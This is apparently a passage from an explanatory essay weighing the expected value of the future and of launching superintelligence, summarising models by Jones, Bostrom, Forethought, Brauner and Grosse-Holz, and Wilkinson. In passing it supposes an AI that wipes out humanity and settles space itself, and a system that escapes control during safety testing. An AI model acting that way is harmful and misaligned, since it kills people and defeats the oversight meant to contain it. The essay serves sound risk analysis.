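In the worked example, every catastrophe has the same value, −400, but a permanent tyranny that tortured its subjects could be far worse than extinction. A small chance of such a future can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If one percentage point of probability moves from the good outcome to a future worth −10,000, the example's expected value falls from 0 to 79 − 80 − 100 = −101.

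In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue that survival is good on average. They add up the welfare of all sentient beings, including animals and any conscious machines, and expect nearly all of it to lie in futures where humanity or its successors settle space.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine humanity spreading to other planets much as it is now, along with its animals. In their model, this future has positive value if each being's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative value if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth of a person by neuron count, but for a thousandth by the square root. This extra weight on animals is enough for the suffering of wild animals to outweigh the happiness of humans. They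 conclude that extrapolating from the present does not settle whether the future's value is positive or negative.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what powerful future agents will want. These agents might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, want things we don't care about, or value exactly what we abhor. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is by far the least likely, because the range of possible aims is vast and very few of them are the reverse of ours. Agents who wanted to cover planets in monuments would do little deliberate good or harm by our standards, while agents who shared even part of our concern for others would create happiness on purpose. Deliberate effort would therefore do more good than harm.

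Harm can also be a side effect. Farmers built factory farms to produce cheap meat, and the animals suffer although hardly anyone wants them to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that future agents might treat conscious machines the same way, and that the machines could greatly outnumber the agents. They reply that, with the same resources, minds designed to be happy would gain much more welfare than minds designed for work would lose, so a small share of resources devoted to happy minds out of benevolence could outweigh the suffering that indifference causes.

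Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it adds little value that our descendants could decline to settle space if they foresaw a bad result. They argue that people wise enough to hold back would probably have made a good future anyway, while cruel or indifferent rulers would go ahead. In one model, they give the value of the future a 90% range from −0.9 to 0.9, and the option to hold back adds only 0.07.

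If humanity went extinct, extraterrestrials or a new intelligent species on Earth might settle space instead, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect their values to be further from ours. Even so, a pessimist about human expansion might not prefer survival. If human expansion is worth −1 and there is a 25% chance that others would take humanity's place, survival is better only if the others would be more than four times as bad. Replacement is much more likely if AI causes the extinction, because an AI that wiped out humanity would probably settle space itself. It might also create vast numbers of digital minds without caring how they felt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think that preventing extinction by AI looks good even to people who are pessimistic about humanity's future.

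Overall, they find space settlement positive on a majority of views that judge the future by welfare, though not an overwhelming one. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to their essay, sets out key uncertainties about that thesis. Objections to the thesis are partly moral and partly about what the future will contain.

The moral objection is about whether happiness can make up for agony. If it always can, a world with billions of people in constant torment could be better than one where everyone flourishes, as long as it also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. One way to avoid it is to hold that no amount of happiness compensates for extreme suffering, but then a galaxy of flourishing civilisations with one tortured inhabitant is worse than an empty galaxy, which is also hard to believe.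 Many people will settle somewhere in between. A future with 20 units of happiness for each unit of suffering is good if suffering has ten times the weight of happiness, and bad if it has thirty times the weight.

The factual objection is that good futures may be harder to bring about than bad ones. Most people want friendship, knowledge and freedom as well as pleasure, and many would refuse a lifetime in a machine that supplied only pleasant experiences. If a good future needs all of these, while pain alone is enough to make a future bad, future agents could put far more effort into doing good than harm and still make things worse overall. Moral progress is only a partial safeguard. A 1921 forecast that people would grow kinder to animals would have been right about many pets but badly wrong about chickens.

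The argument from preferences gives good reason to doubt that anyone will fill the universe with suffering for its own sake. It gives much less reason to doubt that suffering will arise from indifference, as it did in factory farming. The overall verdict then depends on how much good future agents do deliberately compared with the harm they cause by neglect, and nobody has data on that ratio.

### A ceiling on goodness without a floor under badness

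*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes a view on which survival has a negative expected value even if terrible futures are extraordinarily unlikely. The view starts from an appealing intuition about a utopia of 100 billion people who are free, safe and wonderfully happy, on an Earth whose natural world has recovered. Few of us would give up this future for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. That suggests that this utopia is already fairly close to the best possible, so goodness may have a ceiling. The value of a world could always rise with its total wellbeing, but by less and less as it nears that ceiling.

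Badness doesn't seem to level off in the same way. Suppose humanity is heading for a future in which the whole solar system is filled with beings in excruciating pain. A new technology would either bring a painless end before that begins or cause a version with ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, using the technology makes sense only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. If badness had a floor and the original hell were already close to it, the larger hell would be hardly any worse, and even a slim chance of escape would justify the risk. Forethought finds a floor very implausible, because making a hell much bigger would always make it much worse.

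The utopia now has a value of +1 and extinction a value of 0. Forethought estimates that humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If someone turned all of them over to suffering, the result would be at least 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. The break-even formula then gives 1/(1 + 10²²), or about one in 10²², which is close to the chance of a fair coin landing heads 73 times in a row. Anyone who thinks the hellish future is more likely than that must conclude, on this view, that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

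Forethought offers this as a difficulty for people who believe in a ceiling, and does not recommend acting on it. There are several ways to respond:

- **Reject the ceiling.** If a flourishing universe would be 10²² times as good as one flourishing solar system, the comparison is between two astronomical outcomes, and what matters is which is likelier. A ceiling also has an odd consequence of its own. The value of helping someone today would depend on how many happy people lived in ancient societies or on distant planets, because they would affect how close the universe already was to the limit.
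- **Accept a floor.** If the worst possible future were 100 times as bad as the utopia is good, the break-even probability would be about 1%, which is low but no longer absurd. The price is having to say that beyond some point, adding more tortured people makes almost no difference.
- **Ignore minuscule probabilities.** Some people think that chances as small as one in 10²² should play no part in decisions. But a ceiling appealed to many of its supporters partly because it stops tiny chances of vast goods from dominating every choice, and without a floor the same problem returns with tiny chances of vast evils. A universe of deliberate suffering may also be too likely to ignore.

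Dividing space among different groups makes matters worse for a view with a ceiling and no floor, even though it would prevent a single tyrant from controlling everything. If utopia anywhere nearly reaches the ceiling, flourishing in other star systems adds almost nothing, while one solar system of intense suffering could cancel all the good. Forethought concludes that a divided future would probably have negative value if some groups produced bad things.

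Moral uncertainty offers a more promising reply, because nobody has to be certain of the view. Suppose someone is evenly split between it and a view on which the best and worst uses of the universe are equally good and bad. Averaging the two views requires a common scale. If both assign −1 to the worst possible future, utopia is worth almost nothing on the view with a ceiling and +1 on the other. Survival is then good in expectation as long as the best use of the universe is more than twice as likely as the worst. If instead both views assign +1 to the best possible future, the worst is −10²² on the view with a ceiling and again outweighs everything else. Forethought points out that philosophers disagree about how to make such comparisons, and even about whether they mean anything.

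Even someone who thinks survival has negative expected value would have strong reasons not to try to cause extinction. Nearly everyone else opposes it, violent attempts could cause terrible suffering, and an AI that replaced humanity might create the future they feared. They could do more good by making the worst futures less likely, which people with different values would also support.

### What evidence could settle

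Evidence most directly informs estimates of the probability of catastrophe, p, and the loss from waiting, W. Safety researchers can measure whether a year of work makes AI systems more reliable, doctors can test whether treatments for ageing work, and governments can track how quickly other technologies are making the world more dangerous. Such findings would change people's estimates of p and W whatever their moral outlook, though no experiment could establish the exact probability of a one-off catastrophe.

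No empirical finding could show whether people who might never exist should count, whether a happy life in a million years matters as much as one today, or how much happiness it takes to outweigh an hour of agony. Animals and digital minds raise both empirical and moral questions. Neuroscientists may learn which creatures feel pain, but even a complete map of an insect's brain would not show whether its welfare should count in proportion to its number of neurons or to the square root of that number.

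People who can't decide between two sets of values can still calculate a break-even probability if they can place both on one scale. Someone evenly split between −400 and −900 for a catastrophe should use the average, −650. With g at 100 and W at 0, the break-even probability is then 100/750, or 13.3%. This is lower than 15%, the midpoint of the two separate break-even probabilities, because more is at stake under the more pessimistic valuation.

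The four sets of assumptions in the table give different verdicts only when the risk of catastrophe is between 10% and 30%. At a 5% risk, the transition beats the baseline under all four, and at 35% it loses under all four. For people whose values fall within the table's range, strong evidence that the risk is as low as 5% or as high as 35% would therefore settle whether to go ahead. Someone who values a catastrophe at −10,000 has a break-even probability of about 1%, and so would still reject the transition at a 5% risk.

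## How much risk would the gains justify for people alive today?

For people alive today, the acceptable risk depends mainly on whether advanced AI would only make them richer or would also let them live much longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones finds that, on his preferred assumptions, greater wealth alone justifies a few percent risk of extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that an AI able to cure ageing would raise average life expectancy even at a 97% risk of extinction. Extinction is the only catastrophe in both models.

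### Growth against extinction

In Jones's first model, society decides only how long to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a small chance of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the growth and risk arrive at once. If people survive, they then enjoy the higher consumption for ever.

Suppose society has decided on some number of years and is considering one more. The benefit is 10% more consumption in every later year. The cost, if the yearly risk is 1%, is a 1% chance of losing all those later years. Jones makes the two comparable by measuring the value of a year of life in years of consumption. If a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year, a 1% chance of losing it costs 6% of a year's consumption, and the extra 10% is a good bargain. If it is worth twelve times as much, the cost is 12% and the bargain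 is bad. Society should therefore stop when

value of a year of life = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

Calculus gives the same rule. Let g now be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, T the years of use, c consumption, and u(c) the wellbeing that a person gets from a year at that consumption, with death at zero. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT), and consumption grows in proportion to e^(gT), so expected wellbeing is proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c). Using the AI slightly longer adds wellbeing in proportion to g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption, and loses it in proportion to δ × u(c). At the best stopping point the two are equal:

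u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States today, Jones starts from a typical figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times average annual consumption of $40,000.

At a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 10, so the AI is worth using until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. At 2%, the right side is 5, which is already less than the value of a year of life, so society should not use the AI at all. The dividing line is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Nobody can measure the yearly risk that precisely, and Jones says his two values are "completely made up".

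### Why the curvature of utility matters

A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast the value rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion.

When that number is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones's figures then give wellbeing of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American average. The average American is at 6, doubling consumption brings 6.5, and quadrupling it brings 6.75. Wellbeing can't exceed 7 however much consumption grows, so on this scale people in rich countries already have most of the wellbeing that consumption can provide.

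These are the results for a yearly risk of 1%:

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, by which time the total risk has reached one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, consumption only has to rise by 57%.

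Log utility also has the odd consequence that making AI safer can increase the total risk, because society would use it for much longer. If safety researchers halved the yearly risk to 0.5%, the optimal period of use under the same formula would be 140 years, and the total chance of extinction would rise from 33% to 50%. With a risk aversion of 2, halving the yearly risk extends use from 4.5 years to 11, and the total risk rises only from about 4% to 5%.

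The acceptable risk also depends on income. At a risk aversion of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%. Someone with twice the average values it at 13 years' consumption and should accept only up to 0.8%. The poor have more to gain from growth, so a decision made by wealthy people in a wealthy country could be too cautious for most of the world. It could also impose the risk on people who would never benefit from the growth, a possibility the model leaves out because it assumes the same 10% growth for everyone.

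### What longer lives add

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. The AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the break-even probability of extinction in each case.

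| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With exactly log utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1.

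At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk. It would raise the average American's utility from 6 to the ceiling of 7, which would justify a risk of 1/7, or 14.3%, if incomes would otherwise never change. But incomes would grow by 2% a year anyway. After discounting, that growth provides half of the same gain, so the justified risk is half as high.

Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, net of births, and the 1% death rate brings the total to 2%. At that rate, an endless stream of equally good years is worth 50 years today. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which raises the value to about 67 years. Giving up 50 years for a chance of 67 is worthwhile if the chance of losing everything is below 25%. The lower death rate accounts for nearly all of the 29% in the table, and faster growth accounts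 for the rest.

For someone with a risk aversion of 2 who puts the risk at AI Impacts' median of 10%, the gamble is bad if AI only raises incomes and good if it also halves the death rate. Jones thinks an AI that could speed up growth that much would surely reduce deaths too, which is plausible, but a halving is a large effect to assume. If the halving had only an even chance, the break-even probability with 10% growth would be about 19%.

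Discounting the future less widens the gap between the estimates. Jones lowers the total discount rate without AI from 2% to 0.55%, keeping risk aversion at 2 and consumption infinite. If AI doesn't change the death rate, the break-even probability of extinction is 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the break-even probability is 91.2%, because the extra years of life are also far more valuable.

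Jones's total includes people born later, so his calculation is not strictly about people alive today. He also omits the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. According to Bostrom's summary, Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of the model adds growth from sources other than AI and progress on safety during a pause. Both additions weaken the case for using AI immediately. In Jones's first model, for example, a pause that cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1% would make AI worth using when it otherwise would not be. Jones examined spending on safety in a later paper.

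### The 97% threshold

Bostrom counts years of life and leaves out economic growth. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007).

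These lifespans result in the break-even probability of about 97% given in the earlier comparison with never launching. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the break-even probability would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing turned out to be very hard to treat, it would drop to 33%, or 67% with life twice as good.

The 1,400-year figure is an assumption about medicine that Bostrom considers conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. The assumption that everyone would get the treatment is less conservative. The calculation also leaves out later generations and any benefit from waiting, and it values the thousandth extra year as highly as the first.

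Discounting makes a large difference to this calculation. If each future year counts for 3% less than the one before, the 40 years shrink to about 18 and the 1,400 to about 33. The limit then falls from 97% to 44%.

### When to launch

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. Waiting lets researchers make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In his basic model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which matches a life expectancy of 40 more years. The chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year.

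Suppose launching advanced AI now has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone, and each year of delay cuts that risk by a tenth. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying of other causes during that year, but half of those people would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so waiting adds only about 1.25 points to their risk of death. Waiting is clearly better. Once the risk of catastrophe is down to 15%, another year of delay removes about 1.5 points and adds about 2.1, so launching is better.

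The two effects balance at a particular level of risk. If m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after it, and r the rate at which the risk declines, Bostrom's formula implies that the best risk to launch at is

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and the risk falling by 10% a year (r = 0.105), this threshold is 18.6%. Someone who starts with a 50% risk waits 9.4 years for it to fall that far, while someone who starts with a 15% risk launches immediately. The delays below come from Bostrom's table, and the last column is calculated with the formula.

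| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Risk at launch after any wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

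A short wait is best when safety work goes very fast, because researchers soon finish most of it. A short wait is also best when the work goes very slowly and the starting risk isn't extreme, because waiting achieves little. A long wait is best only when the starting risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace.

The delays seem short, but some of the remaining risks are very high. In the model, if safety improves by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone, because most people alive today would die before the risk fell much.

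The best launch date hardly depends on whether success brings 1,400 years of life or far more. With 10% yearly progress, the risk at which it is best to launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2% if success brought a million years. The death rate during the wait matters much more. If ordinary medicine halved it to 1.25%, people starting from a 20% risk should wait more than six years instead of eight months.

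### Discounting and the value of extra years

Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of the centuries at stake more than the value of the next few decades. For a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes Bostrom's advice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. For an 80% starting risk that falls by 0.1% a year, his discounted table gives a wait of 612 years. At the model's death rate, only about one in four million people alive today would live that long.

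If life after the launch would be better as well as longer, impatience favors an earlier launch, because people want to reach that life sooner. Doubling the quality of life eliminates the 29-year wait. But a better life after the launch also makes it more important to survive the launch. With 10% yearly progress and 3% discounting, even an infinitely good life justifies an immediate launch only when the risk is below 34%.

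Bostrom then drops the assumption that every extra year has the same value. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. To account for the diminishing value of extra years, he uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from studies in health economics, which lengthens the recommended waits a little. At a 20% risk with 10% yearly progress, for instance, the recommended wait rises from zero to just over a year.

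A curvature of 0.26 is mild. A person with that curvature who has 40 years left and doesn't discount the future would refuse a coin flip between death and 80 years, but would accept one between death and 102 years. Many people would surely refuse both. In the simple choice between now and never, this curvature lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. The estimates describe how people value the length of ordinary lives, so applying them to a lifespan of 1,400 years is a guess. Jones's curvature of 2 would not be a suitable replacement, because it describes how people value consumption.

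### Moving fast, then pausing

A steady rate of safety progress is unrealistic. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope the lessons carry over. Once they have the actual system, they can test it in confinement, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom therefore expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then slower but still fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns.

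Under these assumptions, a month of delay improves safety most just after the system becomes available and before its developers deploy it widely. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts from a few months to a few years. When he also lets the decision-maker choose how quickly to reach that point, it is often best to get there sooner than by default. His slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" describes this combination of reaching the point quickly and then pausing before wide deployment.

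The advice to hurry depends on safety work speeding up once developers have a superintelligence to study, which nobody has yet been able to test. If the work went no faster with the real system than with its predecessors, slowing down early would be as good as slowing down late. The plan also assumes that developers can keep control of the system while they study it, since a system that escaped during testing would in effect be launched before the safety work was finished.

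Bostrom also models safety tests. The decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is and regards seven starting risks, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. A new test takes place each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing equals its current risk, so a system with an 80% risk usually fails and one with a 20% risk usually passes. Such tests can expose very dangerous systems but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, launching early after a run of passes and delaying after failures gives better results than any fixed launch date. This helps only if the people in charge would delay after a failure.

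People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch of superintelligence suits them better than it suits the young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore makes the best launch date earlier. Bostrom considers the view that about 70 years is a full life and further years add little, which would favor the young and a later launch. He rejects it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which he assumes a successful superintelligence would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

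### How a pause could go wrong

A pause that looks ideal in a model could do harm in practice, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Developers might move their work underground or to less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI development towards military projects with less oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capability could jump suddenly when it ended, leaving society little time to adapt. A temporary pause could also become permanent, either by law or because each new group of leaders found a reason to extend it.

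The danger of a pause depends on who carries it out. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer slowing down to take extra precautions while it is still ahead. This needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up, but it offers little time, since he puts current leads at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but might become an entrenched bureaucracy. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad, but only with strict enforcement, which might become oppressive. He sees some promise in a narrower agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance.

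Bostrom presents these as possibilities and doesn't assign them probabilities. He acknowledges that failed calls for a pause might also do good, for instance by raising spending on safety. Several of the dangers are also reasons to design a pause carefully. A fixed end date and a rule against building up computing power would address at least two of them.

### Whose preferences count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse for a reckless recommendation. Bostrom can tell critics that he was only exploring what one moral view implies, but policymakers may still take the numbers literally. Bostrom does write that the analysis supports no particular policy on its own. But Bostrom's paper also ends with a practical slogan, and its abstract compares superintelligence, without qualification, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, so a hurried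 reader could easily miss the disclaimer.

Haggstrom also argues that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and neglects their preferences. He suspects most people would be baffled to hear that a lifespan of 1,000 years could compensate for a large risk of everyone dying in 2030. He has no survey to support this, nor does Bostrom have one showing the opposite. Many people don't want to live for centuries, and many want their children to grow up and humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the old may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want haste for their grandparents', but this argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

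Bostrom has told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He regards it as one part of a more plausible mixture and thinks it worth working out what each part implies. He has also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people of the distant future. Both points are reasonable, but the person-affecting view gives future people no weight at all, which is very different from giving them less weight than present people.

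Even a small concern for later generations considerably delays the best launch date in the model. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. With no discounting, the best time to launch in the basic model is after about 9 years, when the risk is 32%, and life expectancy is then 774 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that for their descendants, they could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would have halved to 16%.

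The effect is stronger still for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the danger of AI with the other existential risks that build up while humanity waits. According to Bostrom, the best time to launch in that model is when safety work no longer improves the odds of survival faster than the other risks worsen them. If the other risks amount to 0.5% a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait until the AI risk is about 4.5%. With the same rate of progress, the basic life-expectancy model favors launching when the AI risk is 18.6%.

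Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the simple model, a treatment that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies. Almost everybody would find the treatment monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares even slightly about later generations has a reason to think the gamble is worse. Jones's model also equates these two kinds of risk.

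Bostrom has answered that the 97% figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, and that the treatment leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but the model doesn't include them, so anyone who relies on them accepts that life expectancy alone can't settle the question.

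Haggstrom also wants consent and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should support superintelligence before anyone builds it. Bostrom's omission of consent is more noticeable because he compares the decision to surgery, and a doctor can't operate on a competent patient without permission, even when the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life. A vote would not satisfy everyone, because a young majority could delay a treatment that older people need. But at present a few companies and governments could decide for both groups.

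Neither model includes outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Someone who thinks such outcomes are at all likely should accept less risk than either model implies. Bostrom also does not estimate the chance that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence, although he accepts that such an advance could justify a much longer delay. In his example, a treatment that cut age-related decline by 90% would make it sensible to wait as long as 50 years.

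### Why the two papers disagree

The same formula can give both Jones's 4.9% and Bostrom's 97%, depending on the assumptions. The table starts from Jones's second model with a risk aversion of 2 and adds Bostrom's assumptions one at a time, keeping the earlier changes at each step.

| Assumption | Break-even probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and leaves the death rate at 1% | 4.9% |
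| AI also halves the death rate to 0.5% | 29% |
| AI cuts the death rate to Bostrom's 1 in 1,400 | 50% |
| The death rate without AI is 2.5% instead of 1% | 72% |
| Future years count as much as present ones | 97% |

In the last row, economic growth no longer matters, and the gains would justify a 97% risk even if AI left growth at 2%. The high figure comes from assuming that a successful AI would extend life enormously and that years far in the future are worth as much as the next few.

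Each of these assumptions is open to doubt, and small doubts about several of them can together lower the highest acceptable risk substantially. If even a successful superintelligence has only a one-in-ten chance of extending average remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves it at 40, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simple calculation falls from 97% to 77%. Adding a 3% discount rate lowers it to about 7%, the same as Jones's figure for infinite consumption without longer lives.

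## Could the expected value be undefined?

Every expected value calculated so far came from a short list of outcomes, which always has an average. But if there is no limit to how good or bad the future could be, and the extremes become less likely slowly enough, the average doesn't exist, even though every outcome has a finite value. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that humanity's real prospects are like this. If he is right, someone who compares options only by their expected value can never call one option better than another.

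### Finite outcomes without an average

The standard example is the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in *Vexing expectations* (2004). A player tosses a coin until it first lands heads. The payoff depends on the number of tosses and alternates between a gain and a loss.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
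| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | ±2ⁿ/n | ±1/n |

The expected value should be the sum of the last column, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. In this order the sum approaches 0.69. If we instead add four losses after each gain (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/3 − …), the sum approaches 0. With sixteen losses after each gain it approaches −0.69, so the game looks bad instead of good. All three orders eventually include every gain and every loss.

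This happens because the gains alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) add up to infinity and the losses alone add up to minus infinity. The order of addition determines how quickly one total grows relative to the other. When both totals are finite, the order doesn't change the result.

Coin tosses have a natural order, so one could accept 0.69 as the game's value. Nover and Hájek deny that any order is privileged, while *Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) argues that decision theory should be sensitive to order. Even if the order of the tosses can settle the value of a coin game, possible futures have no obvious natural order.

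The Cauchy distribution has the same problem without involving coin tosses. Suppose someone stands one metre from an endless straight wall and shines a torch at it in a random direction. Half the time the spot lands within a metre of the nearest point on the wall, but a beam almost parallel to the wall lands many kilometres away. If v is the spot's distance from that nearest point in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left, its probability density is 1/(π(1 + v²)).

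The average position is undefined, even though left and right mirror each other. If we count only spots within a kilometre, the right side contributes 2.2 metres to the average. Within a thousand kilometres it contributes 4.4 metres, and each further thousandfold increase in the limit adds another 2.2 metres. With no limit, the right side therefore contributes infinity and the left side minus infinity. Like the piles in the Pasadena game, these don't cancel to 0. Taking many readings doesn't help, because the average of a million spots is exactly as scattered as a single spot.

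Both examples have heavy tails, which means that probability falls so slowly as outcomes get more extreme that the extremes can dominate the average. A bell curve also gives some chance to arbitrarily large values, but it has a well-defined average because that chance shrinks very fast.

### Clusters of civilisation

Wilkinson starts from the impersonal view that a life counts equally whenever it is lived, and he assumes that a future's value is the sum of the value in all its lives. He then picks a date, perhaps a thousand or a billion years away, so distant that we have almost no evidence about particular events after it. Humanity, or some other kind of life that matters morally, could survive until then.

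By that time life may have spread to many places. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so groups of galaxies will eventually move apart too fast for light to cross between them. A disaster in one cluster of civilisation could then never reach another. In any given year, each cluster has some chance of dying out and some chance of founding a new one, and Wilkinson assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying out.

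Suppose there is one cluster and both chances are 1% a year. The expected number of clusters next year is 1 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 1, and it stays at one every year after that. With these numbers, all the clusters are certain to die out eventually, so the total number of years they live through is finite. Yet the expected total is infinite, because each year of an endless future adds one expected cluster-year. In most histories the clusters die out fairly early, but in a few they multiply enormously first, and those few keep the average up.

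Nobody knows whether life in these clusters would be good or bad. Wilkinson first assumes the two are equally likely. The good futures then contribute infinity to the expected value and the bad ones minus infinity, as in the Cauchy distribution.

The exact distribution is complicated, so he replaces it with a simpler one that has the same kind of tails and calls it the Aquila game. Its probability density is a/(b + |v|^1.5), where a and b are positive constants. When the size of a future rises a hundredfold, the chance of a future at least that large falls only tenfold. With the Cauchy distribution, which has lighter tails, the chance falls a hundredfold.

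The Aquila game fits the case where a cluster is exactly as likely to found a new one as to die, which seems an implausible coincidence. If each cluster has a 1% chance a year of dying and a 0.9% chance of founding a new one, the average total is 1,000 cluster-years, and if the chance of founding rises to 0.99%, the average is 10,000. If founding is more likely than dying, the clusters may never die out and the total may be infinite, a possibility Wilkinson sets aside.

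The average can be infinite even without this coincidence if the two rates are uncertain. Suppose dying is more likely than founding by somewhere between 0 and 1 percentage points, with every gap in that range equally likely. A gap between 0.01 and 0.1 points is a tenth as likely as one between 0.1 and 1, but it gives a total ten times larger on average. Both ranges therefore add the same amount to the average. So does each further tenfold step towards zero, and because these steps never end, the average is infinite.

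Wilkinson admits that his model is very speculative, but his argument doesn't require it to be likely. Suppose someone gives the model a one-in-a-billion chance of being right and is otherwise sure that the AI transition is worth +25, as in the running example at a 15% risk. The overall expected value is then the sum of almost exactly 25 from the familiar part and a billionth of the Aquila game's expected value. The game's good outcomes contribute positive infinity and its bad outcomes negative infinity. Both remain infinite when multiplied by a billionth, so the sum is undefined. It stays undefined when events before the distant date are included, unless good events before that date are correlated with bad events after it in a very precise way.

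A shorter argument, which Wilkinson finds less convincing, is that someone might one day play a Pasadena game with lives at stake, and any chance of that would make the expected value undefined. But perhaps we know that nobody ever will, because such a game might break the laws of physics.

### Objections to the model

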